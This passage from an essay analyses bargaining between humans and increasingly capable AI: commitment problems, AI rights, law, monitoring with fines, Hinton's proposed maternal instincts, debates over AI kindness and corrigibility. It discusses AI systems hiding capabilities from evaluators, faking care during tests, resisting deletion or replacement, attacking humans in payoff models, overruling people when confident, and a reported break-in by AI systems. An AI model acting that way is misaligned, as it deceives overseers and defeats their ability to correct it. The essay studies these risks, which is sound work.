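In the contest models, both sides could gain by avoiding a fight. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that a deal both sides would prefer to fighting exists under very broad conditions. Rational states may still fight because they hide how strong or determined they are, or because they can't trust each other to keep the deal. A *commitment problem* arises when a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

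Suppose two sides dispute a valley whose harvest is worth 1 every year. The side that is growing weaker can fight now, while the odds are even, and expect 0.4 a year from then on if the war would ruin a fifth of the land. If it waits a year, the other side will be strong enough to take the whole valley and will offer it nothing. The most the growing side can give the weaker side for peace is this year's entire harvest, worth 1.

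Over two years, fighting is worth 0.8 to the declining side, so it takes the harvest and keeps the peace. Over three years, fighting is worth 1.2, so it attacks. An even split in all three years would give each side 1.5. The growing side would agree to that today, but by the second year it would have no reason to keep its promise.

A slower change would be safer. If the declining side could still get 0.3 in the second year, waiting would be worth 1.3 over three years and the peace would hold. The peace would be less secure if the declining side looked further ahead, because it would have more years of losses to fear. Thompson's patient superintelligence, by contrast, spares people because it values its future income.

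Powell (2006) found much the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in bargains over things that affect future bargaining power. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Czech borderlands, which held many of Czechoslovakia's fortifications. Hitler said he would demand no more territory in Europe, but his army occupied Prague the following March. When the Czechs gave up the borderlands, they also lost their best means of holding him to his word.

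Stronger powers have often dropped treaties with weaker peoples once the terms became inconvenient. In 1868, after a war that had gone badly for its army, the United States recognised the Black Hills as part of a Lakota reservation. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and in 1877 the government took the hills. The treaty was more useful to later generations, as with the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land. By then the Lakota could not force the government to pay, and depended on American judges to enforce the treaty.

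*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that some weak but rising states, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War, went to war even though the models imply that rising states should avoid war because they will be stronger later. It may also be hard to say whether an AI is rising or declining. AI in general may be gaining power while a particular system is about to lose all of its power because its developer plans to replace it next month. Like a declining state, that system has a reason to act before it loses power.

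### Stopping while people still can

People who expect to lose ground to AI may be able to stop building more capable systems, a milder option than fighting. Mohseni adds this choice to his bargaining model. People start with an agreement with the AI. They can then halt its development and keep that agreement, or continue and bargain again with a stronger, more independent AI. They halt if the new agreement would leave them with less than the old one.

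Mohseni proves that if an AI can commit itself in advance, people never halt development when continuing could benefit both sides. Suppose people now get 30 and the AI gets 70. Further development would produce 1,000 to share, but by then the AI would need people so little that it would give them only 20. People therefore halt development and keep their 30. If the AI could make them a promise of 50 that they could rely on, they would continue, and they would get 50 instead of 30 while the AI got 950 instead of 70.

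It is hard to see what commitment could bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides would also have to bargain over the terms, which would reflect how much power each has at the time. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt development.

An AI that cares somewhat about people may even make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, moderate concern leads to more wasteful halting than no concern, because it improves the first agreement and gives people more to lose by continuing. The waste disappears only when the AI's concern is nearly complete.

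In the model, humanity is also a single party that can decide to stop. In practice, if one company halts, a competitor may carry on, and governments worry about rival states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to that race and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A state that expects its rival to become unbeatable next year is in the same position as the declining side in the valley. For a halt to last, people may first need promises from one another that are just as hard to trust.

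### Hanson's retirement among robots

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what future machines will value and too little about what law they will live under. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) begins with his students, most of whom wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived. Experts at a workshop he attended were willing to accept very capable robots, but only with the right values. Hanson thinks both groups should have been concerned mainly with law.

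Hanson argues that someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where she could earn a living, buy things she liked and not fear robbery, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey of values. If she were retiring, demand for her skills would matter less, but she would still need her neighbours to respect her property. He thinks living among vastly more capable robots would be much like this. People would have little to sell, but they could live comfortably on what they owned, as long as the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves.

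The philosopher Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems and all their successors would have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answers that this would require very strict control of every later generation. He thinks it would be much easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties.

A reader of Hanson's original post objected that if people can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too. The comparison with retirement also leaves out two reasons to respect pensioners' property that workers have and an AI would lack. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who live on their savings.

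*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author at first doubted Hanson, explains how law could survive without such sympathies. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law prevents this because a much larger group has committed in advance to side with the victim. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly win over most of that group, and every person they approach might report them.

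A successful robbery would also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 out of 100 equally strong agents rob the other 49, 26 of them could rob the remaining 25 next year. Many of the 51 would therefore be safer if they kept the law in place. This argument doesn't depend on human kindness, so it might also hold among AI systems.

The protection fails against an agent that is stronger than everyone else combined, because that agent doesn't need allies. It is also weaker if there is an obvious line between those who could lose the law's protection and everyone else. AI systems that robbed only humans might not expect to be robbed next, because humans would clearly be a separate group. The author therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and part-human machines that trade and form friendships with people, and opposes separate laws for each group.

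Colonial history gives some support to that worry, since settlers in Australia enforced property rights among themselves but not for Aboriginal people.

### Contracts and property for AI

At present, AI systems are the party without legal protection. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI system is its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, and the police and the courts would take the developer's side.

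Salib and Goldstein model the conflict with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so each ends up with a payoff of 1,000 when both could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment makes little difference because it already expects people to switch it off.

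In the model, a legal right not to be deleted can keep the peace only if people would win enough from a one-sided attack to share with the AI. Under this right, people can still make the AI work for them, but must give it part of what they would have won by attacking. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it will rebel. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone, and then it would attack. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to people, there is enough for both. If it is worth only 3,999, giving the AI 1,000 leaves people with 2,999, and no version of the right keeps the peace. People would also be tempted to take back such a large share, especially if they thought the AI was growing stronger.

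Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems three rights that corporations already have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract lets a seller deliver goods before being paid, because the seller can sue if the buyer doesn't pay. A court couldn't enforce a promise between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, since there might be no court left after a breach. It could enforce ordinary deals, such as one in which an AI invents a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals.

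Both sides gain from each deal, and over time the gains could exceed anything an attack would bring. Suppose each year of trade adds 300 to the 3,000 an AI gets in peacetime. After seven years it has 5,100, more than a surprise attack would have won.

But the AI could also trade for seven years and then attack. Only the trade still to come restrains it at any moment, so the growth of AI brings back the commitment problem. In the valley example, suppose trade would still bring the weaker side 0.2 a year after the balance of power changed. Over three years, peace would be worth 1.4 to that side and fighting 1.2, so it would keep the peace. Over five years, peace would be worth 1.8 and fighting 2, so it would fight. For peace to last indefinitely, the later trade would have to bring the weaker side as much each year as it would get from fighting now.

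Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AI systems rights would make little difference with systems that people can easily control, and none with systems so strong that they neither need people nor fear them. If the first candidates for rights are already that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, "we are dead either way." They expect most systems to fall between these extremes for some time. An AI would have nothing to fear only if it could win quickly and with almost no losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted.

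An AI might also use its new wealth to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not let AI systems improve or copy themselves freely, and would deny them broad privacy rights. They suggest that AI systems might have to report how they use their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the system become ungovernable, since it might cause no immediate harm. People should also keep some ability to fight back, because even an off switch that only worked sometimes would make an attack riskier for the AI.

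If Mohseni is right that an AI's independence matters more than its power, law, promises and oversight might stop binding an AI well before it could do anything it liked.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, argues that no country should give AI systems legal personality at present. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. A car with its own money could pay, but a company could still escape blame by giving its system too little money. Chesterman adds that software can already make binding deals on its owner's behalf. That may be enough for commerce, but it doesn't give the AI any stake in peace, because everything it earns belongs to the owner. He also suggests that the question may eventually be whether AI systems recognise people under the law.

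### Who enforces the rules

Mohseni argues that if people can no longer enforce the law against AI systems themselves, they must rely either on another AI as the enforcer, whose concern for people then becomes crucial, or on a restraint inside the AI, such as the willingness to accept correction that Russell proposes. Such a restraint is a form of alignment, so people would still have to get an AI's values right.

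Mohseni's argument weakens Hanson's case but doesn't make law useless. A country can keep order even when some police officers are corrupt, if enough honest ones are watching them. Likewise, if AI systems police one another, people need to trust enough of them, which is easier than trusting all of them.

Another part of Mohseni's model gives some idea of how much enforcement would be enough. Suppose aligned AI systems leave 10 percent of their resources to people, while misaligned ones leave nothing. If systems spread in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones will gradually take over unless monitors catch and fine them. To prevent this, the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the share of resources confiscated, must be at least 10 percent.

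The monitors may themselves be AI systems from the same population, and Mohseni assumes that the misaligned ones catch nobody. With a fine of half a system's resources, the outcome depends on how good the aligned monitors are:

| Chance that an aligned monitor detects a misaligned system | Misaligned systems die out if they begin as |
|---|---|
| 80% | Less than 75% of the population |
| 40% | Less than 50% |
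| 25% | Less than 20% |
| Below 20% | They spread from any starting share |

As detection gets harder, a few bad systems can become enough to tip the whole population. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one AI with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, so a police force made up of such copies might be all honest or all corrupt. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population they watch.

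### Checking work that you don't understand

Economists call someone who delegates a task a *principal* and whoever carries it out an *agent*. The agent usually knows more than the principal about its own abilities and about what it did. For example, a homeowner who hires a roofer can't see from the ground whether he used cheap felt.

She could pay for an inspection. If the cheap felt saves the roofer £1,000 and an inspector would notice it half the time, a fine of just over £2,000 would deter him. If the inspector would notice it only once in 200 times, the fine would have to be more than £200,000, which he may not have. So a larger fine can make up for poor inspection only if the agent can pay it. This is another argument for letting AI systems own property, though a more capable system might also gain more from breaking the rules.

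The owner could instead hold back some of the money until the roof had survived five winters. She doesn't need to understand roofing for that, but she needs results that appear in time and that the roofer can't fake. But ten years might pass before anyone discovered that an AI had given bad economic advice or had designed its successor to serve its own goals.

People manage to employ surgeons and lawyers who know far more than they do by relying on other professionals to license these experts, give second opinions and testify when something goes wrong. A patient diagnosed by an AI could similarly ask a second AI about the diagnosis, but she would then have to decide whether to trust the second one.

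An agent may also hide how capable it is. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by appearing weaker, even if it means well. Suppose it gains 100 units of utility from continuing to operate, and evaluators have a 30 percent chance of detecting the pretence. Hiding then benefits the AI whenever the pretence itself reduces its utility by less than 70 units. If highly capable systems are also fairly rare, all of them hide their abilities in the model, so tests no longer show which systems are dangerous. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

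Chess ratings give a rough idea of how quickly an overseer's chances could fall as the gap in ability grows. In the Elo system, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a win.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

If catching an AI were like winning at chess, an overseer rated 400 points lower would succeed about 9 percent of the time. That would not be often enough for the fines in Mohseni's model to deter a misaligned system. Even if the monitors confiscated everything the system owned whenever they caught it, the expected fine would be about 9 percent of its property, just under the 10 percent it saves by leaving people nothing.

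But overseers can set terms that favor them, which may let them control a more capable system. A strong club player may beat a grandmaster who has to start without a queen. Similarly, a developer can cut off a system's internet access, run the same test a thousand times or refuse to use work that nobody can check.

Repeated violations are also easier to catch. An overseer with a 9 percent chance of catching each violation has about a 61 percent chance of catching at least one of ten, if the chances are independent. But an overseer with a blind spot may miss all ten. A good record of catching habitual cheating also gives little protection against a single irreversible act.

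### Pledges while people still have leverage

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI systems had acted outside their authorisation, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. The companies had built these systems and could study them more closely than anyone else, but their safeguards had failed. The companies could still restrict the systems or stop work on them. In Mohseni's model, the best time to make commitments about what happens later is while they have that power.

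That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic said it would take in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment.

Evaluators who work inside a company may learn things that testing a finished product can't show, such as how developers trained a system and which warnings they ignored. How much this helps depends on what the company lets them see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on their findings. A very capable AI would have the same advantage in ability over the evaluators as over the developers, so evaluators may do more to keep companies honest than to detect an AI that is hiding something.

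The pledges come from companies, whose circumstances can change as quickly as those of rival states. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and it would be more tempted to do so if a competitor were about to overtake it. A legal duty to admit them would be harder to escape. Governments can still impose one, because AI companies need land, chips and electricity that governments can withhold.

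## Whether a stronger agent's care would be enough

Trade and law protect a weaker party only while the stronger one has something to gain or lose. A stronger party that cared about people would have a reason to treat them well even when it had neither. Parents, for example, feed babies who can't trade with them or bring a legal claim against them.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, wants to build that kind of care into AI by giving it "maternal instincts". In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that companies won't be able to keep much smarter systems submissive, because the systems will find ways around any control. He said an AI might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He thinks a baby controlling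 its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes another of Geoffrey Hinton's comparisons, in which AI is a cute tiger cub that may want to kill its owners when it grows up. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he used the comparison again at a festival in Tenerife this October. He said getting rid of AI isn't an option because it offers too many benefits, so people should change what it will want.

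He also addressed the worry that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and delete the instinct. A mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the urge to get up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good answer because instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to keep whatever goal it has, which would protect a good goal as well as make a bad one hard to remove.

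Hinton's proposal doesn't explain how to make the stronger agent care. He admitted in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to do it technically, and in Toronto in 2026 he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers still have no reliable method. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, Hinton says that evolution put "a huge amount of work" into letting babies control their mothers.

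Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. He argues that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation may stop when incentives change. The missing biology may not matter much in itself, since a machine that reliably protected people would be useful whatever it was made of. But engineers can't copy the biological mechanism, and they would have trouble checking whether a substitute worked. Hinton speaks of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles cheated in emissions tests. An AI that recognised a test could similarly act caring during it and stop afterwards.

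Boran also calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, and says that "maternal instinct" is disputed even in humans. Hinton's proposal could drop the word "maternal", since any strong and lasting concern for people would serve. Boran prefers governance and accountability to a caring machine. Those would help while people can still enforce them, but Hinton is worried about what happens when they no longer can.

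In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sketch how engineers might start to build an AI that cares about people. They trace morality to the care that mammals give their offspring, which spread over time to mates, relatives and larger groups. They propose giving AI a sense of self, an understanding of other minds and empathy. They warn that a system that understands people well can also deceive them well, so they would keep outside oversight and have people make the final decisions. Their proposal is a research plan, and it does not solve Hinton's problem of checking whether the care is real.

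### Would a trace of kindness do?

A mother's care is among the strongest kinds of care. Most people care much less about gorillas, and would give up a little for them but not a lot. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, thinks that even this much care from AIs might keep humanity alive. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, an online post meant to restart the debate, covers his disagreement with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

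Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth. Some people, for example, care a little about what cows themselves want, as well as liking to see them in a field. As he reads Soares and Yudkowsky, they are about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds such confidence odd, because humans are the only intelligent species we can examine and, by his estimate, they would spend at least a million times that share.

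Christiano adds that minds tend to have many untidy preferences, and that at least a trillionth of them could easily turn out to be kind. Training would be unlikely to remove so small a trace, because acting on it would take almost no resources. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, partly because rapid industrialisation and war could kill them even if the AI had some concern for them.

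Yudkowsky argues that we can't count on an AI to spare the Earth just because it has the rest of the solar system to use. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for us by giving up only that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but won't send.

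The comparison shows that a stronger agent won't necessarily help just because helping would take little, and Christiano accepts this. It shows less about an AI with some kindness. Arnault's refusal suggests that he doesn't care about a stranger's bank balance, but he might well pay $77 to save a people from extinction. On Yudkowsky's figures, an AI that spent a millionth of its resources on humanity could provide Earth's sunlight about 2,200 times over. A billionth would cover it about twice, and a trillionth would cover only about 1/450 of it. So whether everyone lives could depend on the size of this fraction, and the two sides' estimates of it differ by a few orders of magnitude.

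Sparing people would also require a much larger sacrifice from the AI at first. An AI that has just taken over has no resources beyond the Earth, and sparing farms and cities might delay its first factories by years. The half-billionth figure applies only once it has spread through the solar system, and people have to survive until then.

Soares's main argument is that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, and few of them give the creatures a future they would want. An AI might grant people's wishes, including the foolish ones, so that only the most careful people survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether that meant letting the baby grow up. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend the $5 on a version in which the fish also learned the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise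 spend the small share of resources it set aside for humanity on a version of humanity that it liked better.

His essay *Niceness is unnatural* adds that human kindness depends on particular details of our ancestors' surroundings and of how our brains work. A mind shaped by different details probably wouldn't be kind in the way that matters to us. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If ten separate accidents each made humans somewhat kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and another kind of mind could have some of its own. He also thinks that ordinary helpers notice when people hate the help they are getting, and then try something else or leave those people alone.

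Christiano finds one of the arguments against his view compelling. Evolution had little time to keep optimising people once they became smart, while developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, enough training would remove it.

Soares changed his view slightly during the exchange. He came to think that an AI might keep people alive but warp them in some direction it preferred, though he put the chance of this at perhaps one in a thousand or more. The trace of kindness Christiano describes doesn't clearly rule out this outcome.

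Christiano argues more convincingly on the narrow point that an AI's kindness would not be almost exactly zero, though I find no way to test either side's numbers on a sample of one species. It is less certain how much a trace of kindness would protect people. People do care about animals, but they still keep billions of chickens for meat because they want the meat more. Slight concern protects the weak when the stronger party gives up little to protect them, and an AI with an insatiable goal might find a use for nearly everything people have.

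### How much weight people would need

Christiano measures an AI's care by the share of its spending that goes to people. Mohseni instead models an AI that maximises α times human welfare plus (1 − α) times the output of its own goal, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is small, the AI may spend nothing on people.

Suppose two AIs each give human welfare a weight of 1 percent and their own goal a weight of 99 percent. The first gets the same benefit from every doubling of the resources it spends on its own goal, and values each doubling of people's resources in the same way. It will spend exactly 1 percent of its resources on people. The second wants paperclips, and values the billionth as much as the first. It gives people nothing unless a unit of resources would add at least 99 times as much to human welfare as to the paperclip total. So a little concern for people does more for them if the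 AI's own goal has diminishing returns.

Mohseni's AI is of the second kind, and he asks how much weight it would need once it no longer depends on people. Let κ be its goal output per unit of resources, and x the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Leaving them that share costs the AI κx. The human welfare it secures is worth 0.63, on a scale that runs from 0 for having nothing to 1 for unlimited plenty. The AI gains from leaving them the share only if 0.63α is more than (1 − α)κx, so

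α > κx / (κx + 0.63).

This is a minimum regardless of how the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power needs a higher weight, because it stops giving as soon as the next unit would do more for its own goal. The figures below come from applying Mohseni's formulas to illustrative values.

| Goal output per unit (κ) | Share people need (x) | Minimum weight | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
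|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the first three rows, the AI becomes more capable while people's needs stay the same. It gives up more paperclips for each acre it leaves them, so it has to care more about people to leave the acre alone. In the last two rows, people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows, so the required weight on people stays the same. Which rows are more realistic depends on how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

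The minimum of 0.94 depends on the units we use to count paperclips, so it doesn't mean "94 percent aligned". If we count them in boxes of ten, κ falls from 100 to 10 and the minimum falls to 0.61, though neither the AI nor its behaviour has changed. Mohseni warns about this and claims only that the minimum approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever units we choose, provided we keep them fixed.

Even that claim assumes that human welfare in the model can never exceed 1, while the output of the AI's goal can grow without limit. Under that assumption, the goal eventually outweighs any fixed amount of concern for humans. If the goal could be fully satisfied, as with the robot that wants one cup of coffee, the required weight on human welfare would stop rising. Giving AI goals that can be fully satisfied may therefore be as useful as making it care more about humans.

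The AI might also care about the wrong thing, because developers may train it to care about something they can measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. In Mohseni's model, an AI with a weight of 0.9 on a measure that is only half faithful to human welfare behaves like one with a weight of 0.82 on welfare itself. If the measure is one-tenth faithful, the equivalent weight falls to 0.47. These figures are optimistic because, in the model, the unfaithful part of the measure is a constant that the AI can't affect. A real system might raise reported satisfaction directly, as the video app did by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

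### Whether the care would last

The mother in Hinton's analogy keeps her maternal instinct because she doesn't want to lose it. But even if no AI ever changed its own values, systems that cared less about people could outcompete those that cared more, because an AI that gives resources to people has fewer left for running copies of itself or building successors.

Suppose caring systems leave people 10 percent of their resources, uncaring ones leave nothing, and each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. If 1 percent of the systems are uncaring at the start, they make up half the population after about 44 rounds of growth. If the caring systems give away only 1 percent, it takes about 457 rounds, and if they give away a millionth, about 4.6 million. This supports Christiano's view that competition would hardly reduce a very small amount of kindness. It is less favorable to Hinton's idea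 of AI mothers, which would care more about people than about themselves and would give up some growth in every round as a result.

Large enough fines can reverse the trend, but if the monitors come from the same population, the fines work only while the share of uncaring systems stays below the tipping point.

At present, people do most of the selecting. Developers decide which systems to copy and which to retire, and customers decide which to pay for. Mohseni counts this as a kind of sanction and notes that it looks more like domestication than natural selection. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendly ones. But people can select only for traits they can see, and the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs without realising it gave those conversations above-average approval. This kind of selection may therefore favour systems that seem caring, whether or not they are.

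Caring AIs might also leave the giving to one another, since each would prefer that another one provided what people need to do well. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The most caring AI gives first and its share of the economy shrinks, then the next one gives, and so on. One very kind AI would not be enough, because if any AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below what they need to match their old standard of living.

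The result assumes that the systems, unlike members of a military alliance, don't agree to contribute a share each. It also assumes that they can help people only by giving them resources. But according to BetaKit, Hinton expects caring AIs to protect people from rogue ones. A system that used its resources to police its rivals could slow the process or stop it.

### Who decides what is good for people

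A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and which language it learns. Babies also grow up and make their own choices, whereas the people in Hinton's analogy would stay dependent. One of his slides in Toronto said that the AI should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Boran reports that Hinton prefers the comparison with a mother to one with an assistant because people can't fire their mothers.

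Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, thinks this is the wrong way to frame the problem. She told CNN that AI should preserve human dignity and agency, and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to give it up. Egan adds that Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Hinton could reply that people won't have the choice if machines become much smarter than humans. But the history of the boarding schools supports Li's worry, because Richard Henry Pratt considered himself the Indians' friend and took their children away to make them into something he thought better.

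Stuart Russell proposes a machine that wants to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are. It is meant to avoid this because it has no separate idea of what would be good for people. In a passage Mohseni quotes, Russell says that such a machine "will defer to human control actions". Whether it defers depends on how much it can still learn from those actions.

Suppose the machine is considering an action that would be worth either +10 or −10 to a woman it works for. It can act, do nothing, or ask her and do as she says. She judges correctly 70 percent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. If the machine is 60 percent confident that the action is good, acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it asks, she approves a good action 70 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3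 × 10, or 3.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act | Ask her | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 9 | 6.5 | 0 |

She is 70 percent reliable, so the machine gains by asking her only when it is less than 70 percent confident. At 95 percent, it expects to serve her better by going ahead without asking. A more capable machine will justifiably be confident more often, so it will ask less often, even though its only goal is to give her what she wants.

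The result is worse if the machine is overconfident. A machine that claims 95 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time will act and achieve a value of 2, when asking would have achieved 3. It can't tell that it is overconfident, and it doesn't ask the person who could have corrected it.

People may still understand some things better than a more capable machine does, including their own preferences. A hospital's AI may be much better than a dying patient at predicting how many weeks another operation would give her, but she probably knows better whether she would rather spend those weeks at home. The machine could therefore be very sure what an action will do and still have good reason to ask whether she wants it. This reason to ask protects her less if the machine learns to predict what she wants better than she can say it.

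She may also care about making the decision herself. Suppose being overruled makes any outcome worth 3 less to her. At 95 percent confidence, acting without her is now worth 6 and asking is still worth 6.5, so the machine asks. If the stakes were ten times higher, acting would be worth 87 and asking 65, so it would overrule her. Most people accept something similar from a parent who pulls a child out of the road. They would object if a machine treated every important decision that way. To serve them properly, it would have to give much more weight to their wish to decide.

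Mohseni considers an AI that has its own goal but also cares somewhat about people. Being corrected sets it back on that goal. Suppose the ability to correct the AI accounts for half the weight in people's welfare, and the AI would fully achieve its goal if left uncorrected. If people with full control would correct it 10 percent of the time, it accepts their control only if it puts a weight of at least 0.17 on human welfare. If they would correct it 90 percent of the time, the minimum is 0.64. The AI therefore has to care more about people to accept oversight that works better. These minimums don't rise with capability, though, so moderate care could in principle keep even a superintelligence correctable if its own goal was bounded.

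An AI can respect people's decisions and still strongly influence them. The woman in the example can judge only what the machine tells her, and conversations with AI already change people's opinions, whether or not the AI's claims are true. Zeng and colleagues argue that human values should adapt as AI develops, so that people and AI shape their shared values together. Under that arrangement, the machine could always ask the woman first and do as she said, while her wishes moved steadily closer to what it would have done anyway.

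## Which changes of value count as a loss

A woman whose wishes drift towards what her AI would have done anyway may have lost something, or she may have learned from the AI. People's values also change without a stronger party's influence. Many people who grew up thinking homosexuality was shameful have since come to accept it, and a rule that froze everyone's values would have prevented that change. Preserving values therefore has to allow some changes and not others, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which.

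### Hanson's unaligned descendants

Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that most fear of AI is fear of the future. He assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy for 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty years. Our descendants would soon have values very unlike ours, even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Hanson had already argued, in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, that faster change brings more conflict between generations, because older people live to see powerful younger people whose values they dislike.

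In every earlier age, people's descendants came to hold different values, and Hanson sees no reason why our age should be an exception. Foragers who shared their food and disliked bosses might well have voted against farming if they had foreseen that it would lead to landlords. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them, and that progress happened partly because people did not understand what was changing.

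Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues that AI systems will be our descendants rather than rival aliens. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, which for at least ten thousand years has been mostly culture. Developers are giving AI systems human traits such as friendship, laughter and a respect for law, and he expects the systems to pass these traits on to the AIs they help build. He compares people who fear AI systems to someone who would ban leaving Earth because people in space may one day outnumber those who stayed.

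Hanson also says that natural selection favours siding with one's descendants, however strange they are. That may be true, but it isn't a reason to side with them, just as an evolved taste for sugar isn't a reason to eat all the sugar one can find. And AI systems carry on human values only if training gives them those values, which the pessimists doubt.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents an exchange in which Hanson's opponent says that a few core values, such as happiness, have hardly changed, and that human biology limits how far they can. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. But all the cultures anthropologists have studied come from one kind of brain. Their differences are evidence that human values vary a lot, but not that they vary as much as the values of AI systems could.

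### What Aristotle would have thought

We are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this proves very little about whether we should fix anyone else's, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we set off a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't interfered.

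Carlsmith thinks we should ask what the Greeks would have said after careful thought. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument could have convinced him that nobody is by nature someone else's property, he would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent abolition. Hanson, however, denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If Hanson is right, the Greeks might have stayed horrified by the changes however long they thought about them, and Carlsmith asks why we should want to end up in their position.

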